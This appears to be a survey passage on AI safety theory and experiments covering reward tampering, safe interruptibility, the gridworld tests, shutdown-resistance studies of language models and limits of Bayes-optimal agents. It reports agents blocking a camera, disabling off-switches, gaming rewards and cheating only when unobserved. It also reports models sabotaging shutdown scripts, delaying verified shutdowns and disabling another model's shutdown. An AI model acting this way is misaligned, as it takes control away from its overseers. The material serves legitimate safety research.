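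The MONA experiments compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three kinds of task. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so a high reward no longer meant a correct program. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests did not depend on whether the program later passed, so training did not reward making them easy. In the second, a model made decisions on loan applications and could hide information in an early step for use in a later one. In the third, a grid world, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

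These experiments test blocking a camera, which is an attack on the observation, a problem that the theory of planning with the current reward function leaves open. But they cover only tricks that take several steps. A model that can fool its overseer with a single action will still learn to do so. Like the approval method tested in REALab, MONA needs an overseer to judge which actions will turn out well, and the agent cannot learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognize.

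### Use in large-scale training

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues described turning their designs into practical and scalable algorithms as an important next step. There appears to be no public account of a leading developer training a large model to plan with its current reward model.

The main obstacle to planning with the current reward function is that the agent must keep its predictions separate from its evaluations. Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to do this in model-free agents, and reinforcement learning for language models is mostly model-free. The model produces an answer or works through a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A language model can reason about the consequences of its actions, but nothing in this procedure makes it evaluate them with the reward model. It can also reason in words about its own retraining, so it is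 unsafe to assume that it won't foresee changes to itself.

Systems that plan are not necessarily examples either. DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves, but the model predicts the rewards MuZero will receive, so MuZero maximizes predicted reward signals. Its predecessor AlphaZero scores finished games by the fixed rules of chess or Go. No move can alter those rules, so the reward it will receive always matches the score under the current rules. A closer match is a common technique in which a language model drafts several answers and a reward model picks the best one to show the user. This technique evaluates actions with the current reward model before taking one, but it looks only one step ahead and scores the text of each answer instead of its predicted consequences.

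Developers can get some of the same protection by keeping the grader where the agent cannot reach it. If the agent cannot alter the grader or the record of its scores, the signal at every step equals the current score. This requires no planning or world model. But it depends entirely on the isolation, whereas an agent that plans with current scores would have no reason to attack the grader even if it could.

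## Specification problems and the gridworld tests

Using a reward model introduces the danger of tampering, but Leike and colleagues hope that a good reward model would remove the older specification problems. For example, an agent might be able to earn more reward by disabling its off-switch. Earlier researchers looked for special designs that would remove this incentive. Under the agenda, the user would instead teach the reward model that disabling off-switches is bad, and would treat every other unwanted incentive the same way. They call this a "one-stop solution". Their existence proof shows at most that a suitable reward function exists, so the hope depends on their assumption that a machine can learn it accurately enough.

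They list five examples:

| Problem | What the agent might do | What the agenda cites | Formal treatment by November 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Prevent its own shutdown, or cause it | Three papers, 2015–2017 | Definitions and theorems |
| Side effects | Cause lasting damage unrelated to its task | Three papers, 2017–2018 | Several rival measures |
| Absent supervisor | Cheat when nobody is watching | One paper, 2017 | A single test environment |
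| Containment | Get around measures that confine it | Two papers, 2012 and 2016 | Mostly informal discussion |
| Subagents | Create helpers that don't share the user's aims | A 2016 page on the website Arbital | Orseau's 2014 papers, which the agenda doesn't cite |

The subagent entry is partly rooted in the theory of universal agents, although its citation does not show this. In their May 2018 literature review, Everitt and colleagues trace the problem partly to Orseau's extension of the AIXI framework to agents that can copy themselves. Copies on other machines might keep running after the user shuts down the original.

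### What makes an agent safely interruptible

The off-switch problem had the most developed theory. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, a trip outdoors is worth at most 0.5 on average, so it learns from the interruptions to stay inside, even though the reward function is correct.

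Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment:

$$\text{INT}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here *I*(*h*) is the probability that the operator calls for an interruption after history *h*, π<sup>INT</sup> is the policy the agent must then follow, such as standing still, and π is the agent's own policy. The probability that the agent obeys the call is θ<sub>t</sub>. It approaches 1 over time but has to start below 1, because an agent that never gets to act in some situation can't learn what is best there.

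An agent is safely interruptible if, for every *I* and π<sup>INT</sup>, there is some such sequence of θ<sub>t</sub> under which π approaches the best policy for a world without further interruptions. The agent can learn from a history that includes interruptions, but it must eventually choose as if there will be no more.

Their proof uses a small example in which each step counts half as much as the one before. The agent can repeat an action worth 0.9 forever, for a total of 1.8, or take a route worth 1 per step, for a total of 2. The better route passes through a state where the operator may force the agent to take an action worth 0. If this happens half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive therefore repeats the 0.9 action, and it fails the definition because it avoids the state where the operator can intervene.

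Whether a learning algorithm makes this mistake depends on one term in its update. Q-learning and SARSA both estimate the total reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the estimate toward a target:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\\
\text{SARSA:}\quad & r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})
\end{aligned}$$

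Suppose the agent has just earned 1 for entering the state where interruptions happen. The best action there is worth 2, and the action the operator forces is worth 1 (0 now plus half of 2 later). Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not the operator interrupts. SARSA's target is also 2 without an interruption, but it is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 with one. If interruptions happen half the time, SARSA's target averages 1.75, so SARSA comes to prefer the 0.9 action.

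Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite environments where the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps exploring. Ordinary SARSA is not, but it becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) expresses this difference as a correction for the change of policy. The correction is zero for Q-learning because the Q-learning target doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

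### A universal agent that accepts interruptions

Omohundro and others had argued that a very intelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong reply with a counterexample from the theory of universal agents. They adapt an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011, because the definition of safe interruptibility requires an agent to eventually behave optimally and AIXI doesn't always do so. The adapted agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. They prove that it is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, meaning that its shortfall from optimal behavior, averaged over time, goes to zero.

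This result answers the claim that intelligence must lead to resistance, but it is less useful as a guide to building an off-switch. The agent is uncomputable, and the proof uses θ<sub>t</sub> = 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). At that rate, the agent would still ignore about 7% of the operator's interruptions after a million steps, and getting below 1% would take roughly 10<sup>43</sup> steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ<sub>t</sub> could rise faster.

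### Behavior without incentives

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues complain that Orseau and Armstrong "do not spell out how this affects agent incentives". Orseau and Armstrong's definition specifies the policy an agent ends up with, but not what the agent would gain by breaking its off-switch. A robot that plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to break the switch to stay on, but it also has no reason to repair the switch or avoid breaking it if it is in the way.

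Repairing safety measures is part of a broader goal called corrigibility. Soares and colleagues also required a corrigible agent not to deceive its programmers, as Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) accordingly treats interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility. *Human Control* (2023) defines a stricter property that also forbids the agent from inappropriately influencing a person's decision to switch it off. Suppose a robot reassures its operator because reassurance earns reward, and the operator never presses the button. The robot can satisfy the 2016 definition even though the operator may have lost control of it.

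In a 2024 theorem that Thorstad summarizes, Elliott Thornley showed that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to get by continuing to run, and will cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects afterward. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, apart from the consequences. The agenda proposes teaching the reward model to penalize tampering, which amounts to breaking this assumption.

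The warehouse robot shows that such a reward model must learn more than the task, because the robot learned to stay indoors even though the reward for boxes was correct. To get it outside, the reward model could score a trip that ends in a shutdown as highly as one that ends with a box in the warehouse. It must not score the shutdown trip higher, or the robot will seek out rain in order to be shut down.

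### The gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), published a year before the agenda, turned interruptibility and seven other safety problems into small test environments. Four of the agenda's six authors worked on it, as did Orseau. An agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In most of the environments, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal.

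Each environment has a reward *R*, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function *R*\*, which scores the agent on what the designers want, including safety. *R*\* corresponds to the true reward in the 2017 model of corrupt reward. Many true rewards were possible in that model, but here the designers wrote a single performance function by hand for each grid, and they warn that it may not carry over to other instances of the same problem.

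Leike, Martic and colleagues call a problem one of specification if *R* and *R*\* differ, and one of robustness if they are the same, because the agent then only has to earn the reward on offer despite some difficulty. The researchers suggest giving specification problems priority, because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no reason to correct a faulty reward function.

This division may explain why the agenda lists interruptibility as a specification problem, even though Orseau and Armstrong had studied it with a correct reward function. Reward gaming is a specification problem in the gridworlds, but the agenda treats it as a challenge for reward modeling itself, since an agent can game a learned reward function too.

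In the off-switch environment, the path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the episode ends. A button slightly out of the way disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which reuses the environment, gives a score of 42 for the direct path and 38 for the path via the button. An interrupted episode scores about −100. The expected reward is therefore −29 without the button and 38 with it, so an agent that maximizes reward presses it. The performance function counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the agent scores 4 points more by not pressing the button.

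The whisky environment is a robustness problem. A flask of whisky stands on the direct path to a gold coin. Drinking it earns 5 points but makes the agent act at random 90% of the time. Gallego puts the score for walking around the flask at 44 and the typical score after drinking at about 1.

Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two kinds of neural-network agent for a million steps. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not press it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicted. But Rainbow drank the whisky, and stopped only when the researchers replaced its update rule with SARSA's. They didn't test A2C in the whisky environment because it lacks the exploration setting that the whisky changes.

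In the other specification environments, both agents earned high reward but performed badly. They took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was away, and went back and forth over one tile instead of finishing a boat race. In a garden, they put on a bucket that made every tomato plant look watered. They also did badly on one of the robustness tests, where Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5 after the researchers moved a bridge across a lake of lava by one cell.

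### Ignoring the operator and ignoring the whisky

Rainbow's success with the button and its failure with the whisky have the same cause. Q-learning estimates what the best policy would earn if the agent could follow it, so it disregards both the operator's commands and its own drunkenness. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that Q-learning ignores any such difference between the action an agent chooses and the one it performs. They then tested four algorithms on the off-switch and on a smaller version of the whisky environment:

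| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| SARSA with Orseau and Armstrong's repair | No | Yes |
| Ordinary SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy (keeps whichever policies earn most) | Yes | No |

The 2017 paper attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following. That explanation was wrong, because the repaired SARSA does this and still ignores interruptions. The difference depends on whether the algorithm's objective accounts for the altered actions.

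An algorithm can behave correctly in both environments only if its designers tell it which changes to its actions to ignore. If the training data record the action a drunk agent chose, Q-learning attributes the stumbling to the environment and learns to avoid the flask. If they record the action the agent performed, Q-learning ignores the stumbling. Leike, Martic and colleagues faced the same choice with the off-switch, where Rainbow's good result depended on changing the code to record the forced action. Applying the theorem therefore requires a person to judge the operator's command legitimate and the whisky's effect illegitimate.

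An agent that adapts to oversight can be worse than one that ignores it. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor simulates the agent and blocks it if it cheats in the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning cheated in both, so the supervisor kept catching it, which made the flaw in the reward obvious.

### What the grids kept of the theory

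| Environment | Earlier theory | What it kept | What it simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Safe interruptibility | The operator overrides the agent's actions | One tile, one button, a fixed 50% chance and no recovery within the episode |
| Whisky | Self-modification | An action changes the agent's later policy | The change adds randomness but can't alter the agent's goal |
| Tomato watering | Delusion box | The agent can falsify the observations that earn reward | One ready-made illusion instead of any program |
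| Boat race | Corrupt reward | Worthless behavior earns high reward | One known flaw instead of many possible ones |
| Side effects | Impact measures | Some changes are irreversible | A penalty set by hand: 5 for a box against a wall, 10 for one in a corner |
| Absent supervisor | None for reinforcement learning | – | The agent can always see whether the supervisor is there |

The off-switch environment captures the least of the theory behind it. Leike, Martic and colleagues call its score an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, which can fail if the agent knows beforehand whether an interruption is coming. Such an agent could press the button only when it needed to, evading every interruption and still outscoring an agent that always pressed the button. The whisky environment, by contrast, goes beyond the theory in one respect, because the agent has to find out which actions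 will modify it. The 2016 theorem on self-modification assumed that the agent already knows this.

None of the gridworld environments tests the agenda's remedy, which is to learn the reward from a user. Leike, Martic and colleagues propose that a user could teach a reward predictor that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad, and that the agent should then generalize this to the gridworld button that disables interruption. But they left reward learning out of the test suite because it was harder to express as a gridworld. Their results show that agents trained on a faulty reward behave badly, but this isn't evidence that a learned reward would do better.

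### Language models on the same grids

Gallego came closer to testing the remedy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played five of the environments and wrote rules for themselves after each round. Without safety feedback, Sonnet took the path through the off-switch button. When it also received a one-bit warning after each unsafe action, it learned to avoid the button and scored 42 in all three repetitions. Reflecting on reward alone could make results worse. In the boat race, Sonnet's median hidden score was 20 without reflection and −10 after it reflected on its rewards. A little information about the hidden objective thus helped a lot, but it came from an error-free source that Gallego built from the performance function, which no real user could supply.

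A model can also score well by accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the grids without explaining the goals. One version of Qwen3 scored 41 on the off-switch environment, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, got stuck and concluded that it had picked the item up. All four models nearly solved the whisky environment, with scores of 44 to 48. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller, older models on the visible reward, which widened the gap between that reward and hidden performance.

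### Shutdown tests since 2025

Recent shutdown tests interrupt a trained model in the middle of a task and check whether it stops, whereas Orseau and Armstrong studied what an agent learns from being interrupted repeatedly.

Palisade Research, a safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, according to Palisade's 2025 report *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to.

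The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Thorstad reports that one request to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority. Thorstad objects that these experiments involved one harmless task and that the persistent resistance came largely from one model, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes. They are better evidence for the entry on the agenda's list, which requires only that shutdown interfere with something the agent is trying to do.

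A model may also be right to ignore a shutdown request, since an attacker could have sent it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests into recorded work sessions and let the model check each request's digital signature. In 63,000 tests on seven models, overall non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the kind of session. They also ran tests without the signature check, including some with fake requests hidden in files the model was reading, where the model should keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

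| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

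When the models had no way to check who was asking, those that stopped most readily for real requests tended to stop for fake ones too. Orseau and Armstrong had allowed for this in 2016. They wanted an agent that only designated people could interrupt, for instance with a digitally signed message.

Kimi K3 verified the signature on one shutdown request but still postponed its shutdown because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. Orseau and Armstrong had suggested that an agent with advance notice of an interruption should prepare for it, but this request was for an immediate stop. On the two benchmarks, most models that failed to comply kept working without refusing, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

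Unfinished work may not explain every case of shutdown resistance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good history with, although the prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing a task. The agenda's examples don't include an incentive to keep another model running. A reward model that had learned to penalize an agent for disabling its own off-switch would also have to generalize to other agents' switches.

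## The reward-result gap and the limits of Bayes-optimal agents

Even if a reward model scores every off-switch correctly, an agent trained on it might still behave badly. Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward-result gap, and it is the last of their five challenges. They define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent seems to be optimizing, which is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy.

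Suppose a cleaning robot's reward model correctly gives 1 per step for tidying the rooms upstairs and 0.1 for tidying the hallway, but the robot only ever tidies the hallway. Someone inferring its goals from its behavior would conclude that it valued only the hallway. The definition doesn't distinguish a robot that prefers the hallway from one that can't climb stairs or one that never found the upstairs rooms. It also depends heavily on what "perfect" means. Every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 0 for everything, so behavior alone never identifies a single reward function, and Leike and colleagues don't specify how to choose among those that fit.

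The existence proof leaves room for this gap because it concerns only optimal policies, and training may not find one. Most of the reasons the agenda gives for the gap are practical, such as training that stalls. But it also claims that even "provably Bayes-optimal agents may fail to converge to the optimal policy" because they explore too little, citing Orseau (2013) and Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

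### Why an ideal reasoner stops exploring

An optimal policy earns the most reward possible in the agent's actual environment. A Bayes-optimal policy earns the most on average over all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. According to Leike's thesis, Orseau showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in some computable environments.

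An example in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows how the two kinds of optimality differ. In effect, an agent has two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. The right one gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right button always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and values are scaled so that earning 0.5 forever is worth 0.5.

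At the start, trying the right button once is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the button will ever give a reward is 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 1/103 + 102/103 × 0.45, about 0.455. The agent presses left from then on, and if the right button starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward forever.

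The agent has reasoned correctly from its beliefs. It also learns to predict the results of its own behavior accurately, as Leike and Hutter point out, but it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

### The dogmatic prior

Giving up on the right button was at least a sensible bet, but Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent stick to almost any behavior, however poor.

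Take any policy π that a computer could carry out, such as "stay in the hallway", and any ordinary universal prior with mixture ξ. They construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same experiences, so no evidence can shift its beliefs between them. The agent therefore always gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

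Suppose the cleaning robot is 99% sure that going upstairs means never getting reward again. It earns a safe 0.1 per step in the hallway, and no reward can exceed 1. Going upstairs is then worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per step, a tenth of what it earns by staying. After a million steps in the hallway it is still 99% sure, because nothing that happens there gives it evidence about going upstairs.

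The theorem says that for every computable π and every ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which π's next action is the only Bayes-optimal one after any history *h* that satisfies two conditions. The agent must have followed π so far, and its expected future reward from continuing, by the original beliefs, must exceed ε:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$$

The proof also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. In the hallway example, ε is 1/99. If the expected reward fell below about 0.01 per step, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the robot stays there, since the robot would lose little reward by leaving.

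This prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, as AIXI's definition requires. It corresponds to a different choice of the universal computer *U* that runs the programs. For the hallway robot, the change makes the programs for ordinary environments only about 7 bits longer. A change like that causes Solomonoff's predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, because it sees the right answer after every prediction, whereas AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

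### What this did to AIXI's claim to optimality

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's Pareto optimality is trivial. AIXI also had a claim to the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. But with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior. And any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior.

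A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even on simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would earn by flipping a coin. Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the choice of *U*.

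Bayes-optimal agents do succeed in some settings. An agent that maximizes only its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because it weighs a permanent disaster no more heavily than one bad step. Bayes-optimal agents also converge to the best policy in Markov decision processes where they can always get back to any state, provided they plan further and further ahead as time passes. Leike and Hutter call the computers they used to construct their bad priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

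### Thompson sampling as a partial repair

The following year, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analyzed an agent that draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then updates its beliefs and draws again.

The hallway robot would draw an environment other than the disastrous one about once in 100 times. If going upstairs were the best action in the environment it drew, the robot would go. If nothing bad happened, that single visit would permanently rule out the disastrous environment.

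They proved that the expected difference between this agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in the class, which can include all computable environments, but they could not say how fast. The agent also never entirely stops trying actions that don't help, so it can make some of the same mistakes infinitely often, though with a probability that approaches zero.

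This exploration can lose a lot of reward in the short run. In one of their examples, one lever is known to give slightly less than 1, exactly one of *n* others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the known lever gives 0.95 and there are 100 others. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps pulling the known lever, so over 100 steps it gets 5 less than the best lever would give. If the Thompson agent draws a new environment at every step, it tries about 50 bad levers first and loses about 50. It catches up with the Bayes-optimal agent only after roughly 1,000 steps.

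An agent's regret, its total loss compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that switches to the best policy late loses less and less reward compared with one that followed it from the beginning. If the disaster upstairs is real, this assumption fails, and the robot that went to check will never receive any reward again. By the definition of asymptotic optimality, it would then be acting optimally, because no other action would bring it more reward.

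### Agents that have to try everything

The agenda's fourth challenge is unacceptable outcomes, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. The agent must learn about such mistakes without making them, and must also avoid making them accidentally when its inputs change. Leike and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by García and Fernández for the need to explore safely, not the theory of universal agents. Yet a paper they cite for the reward-result gap contains a warning about traps. In that paper, Leike and Hutter observed that BayesExp, an agent that fixes AIXI's lack of exploration, must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

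Cohen and colleagues turned this warning into a theorem two years after the agenda. They assume that the agent's true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward at every step forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event will either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", like a robot that has permanently locked itself in a cupboard where it can no longer harm itself.

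The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only *n* times, although it keeps getting opportunities. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after try number *n* + 1. In that environment the agent would miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep trying everything.
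2. If destruction stays within reach, some course of action has at least a fixed probability of causing it each time. With a probability of 1%, the agent survives 100 tries with a chance of 37%, and 1,000 tries with a chance of 0.004%.

The first step reverses the dogmatic prior, in which a belief in endless punishment can keep a Bayes-optimal agent from ever exploring. Here, the mere possibility of endless reward forces an asymptotically optimal agent to explore forever. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he gave up asymptotic optimality by never testing it. In this light, Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's tendency to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior".

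Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal on average over time. They include Thompson sampling in that group, a question the 2016 paper left open, and say that it too gets destroyed or incapacitated.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible and the theorem on decoupled feedback both rely on this assumption. It holds for a video game that restarts, but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase and be unable to get back up.

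Their alternative, an agent named Mentee, never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a mentor choose the actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The mentor can be mediocre at the task but must be safe.

This differs from what the agenda asks of its users, who evaluate behavior and need not produce it. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to think that evaluation is sometimes harder. A person may never carry out a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar, but may also fail to recognize the danger when an agent proposes it. The agenda's second assumption, that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior, is least reliable in such cases.

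### Do the theorems explain failures of neural agents?

Only one of the main causes in the agenda's list is clearly shared by ideal and neural agents.

| Cause of the gap | Neural agent | Bayes-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | May never reach the first reward, so it has nothing to learn from | Can plan toward rewards it hasn't yet seen |
| Rewards of the wrong size | Learning steps are too large or too small | No effect, since multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the best plan the same |
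| Poor hyperparameters (the settings of the learning algorithm) | Training stalls | No effect, since it has no training to stall |
| Too little exploration | Rarely or never samples the better action | Judges the better action not worth a try |
| Inputs crafted by an adversary | Small changes to an image can change its behavior | Depends on whether its beliefs allow for an adversary |

Even the shared cause, too little exploration, works differently in the two agents. The theorem's robot stays in the hallway because it has evaluated going upstairs and rejected it. A neural agent more often stays because training reinforced what it happened to do there. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going upstairs on each try, there is about a 90% chance that it never goes in 1,000 training tries. An engineer would make its behavior more random or show it examples, and neither remedy requires a theory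 of priors.

The theorems are therefore poor explanations of why a particular neural agent failed, but they show that even a flawless reasoner can fail in these ways. Better learning algorithms should reduce stalled training, but they may not eliminate the reward-result gap, because no improvement in reasoning alone can guarantee that an agent discovers what it has never tried.

The persistence of early biases is a looser parallel. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how a model's starting point affects the outcome of reinforcement learning, and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics". A starting policy resembles a prior in this respect, although it contains no beliefs about what would happen otherwise.

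A more practical result concerns neural agents, many of which explore by occasionally acting at random. Cohen and colleagues note that this can fail in general environments. Suppose an agent acts at random with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, and valuable opportunities come up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to only 1 over an infinite lifetime.

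The agenda's setup also weakens one part of the argument. AIXI learns the reward for an action only by taking it, whereas a reward model that is accurate off-policy can score places the agent has never been. The hallway robot would know how much tidy bedrooms are worth, but it could still stay in the hallway if it wrongly believed the stairs would collapse.

The sentence about Bayes-optimal agents passes all three tests of inheritance. Leike and colleagues cite the two papers, use "Bayes-optimal" in the same sense, and would have no support for the claim if the theorems were false. The reward-result gap as a whole fails the third test, because sparse rewards and stalled training would create a gap even if the theorems were false.

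### The wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also explore thoroughly, earn full reward in training and still learn the wrong goal. In the standard example, an agent trained to reach a coin kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the rewarded one only during training.

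The agenda's definition fits this case well, since the agent was rewarded for getting the coin but behaves as if it were rewarded for being at the right-hand end. When the coin is always at that end, however, both reward functions lead to the same behavior, so even perfect inverse reinforcement learning couldn't distinguish between them using only the training levels. Leike and colleagues list a change in the situations an agent meets as a cause of the gap, but they don't discuss an agent that competently pursues something else.

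Theorems about AIXI can't explain goal misgeneralization, because AIXI maximizes reward by definition. In the coin agent's place, it would notice that running right no longer earned reward. The hallway robot has the right goal but a false belief about the stairs, while the coin agent may understand the level and still pursue the wrong goal.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how such substitutes spread during training. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in how common a trait is to the trait's correlation with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question, and four are correct. Three of the correct answers and one of the six wrong ones flatter the user. If training leaves only the correct answers, in the same proportions, flattery rises from 40% to 75%,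 although the reward did not depend on it.

In the paper's first experiment, a small artificial policy earned reward for the quality of its actions, and each action also had a trait that the reward function ignored. As the equation predicted, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. A trait that no available action had could not change in frequency. This is the neural version of the exploration problem, and it means that even a perfect reward can't teach a behavior the model never produces.

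*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait and remove it, instead of correcting the trait afterwards.

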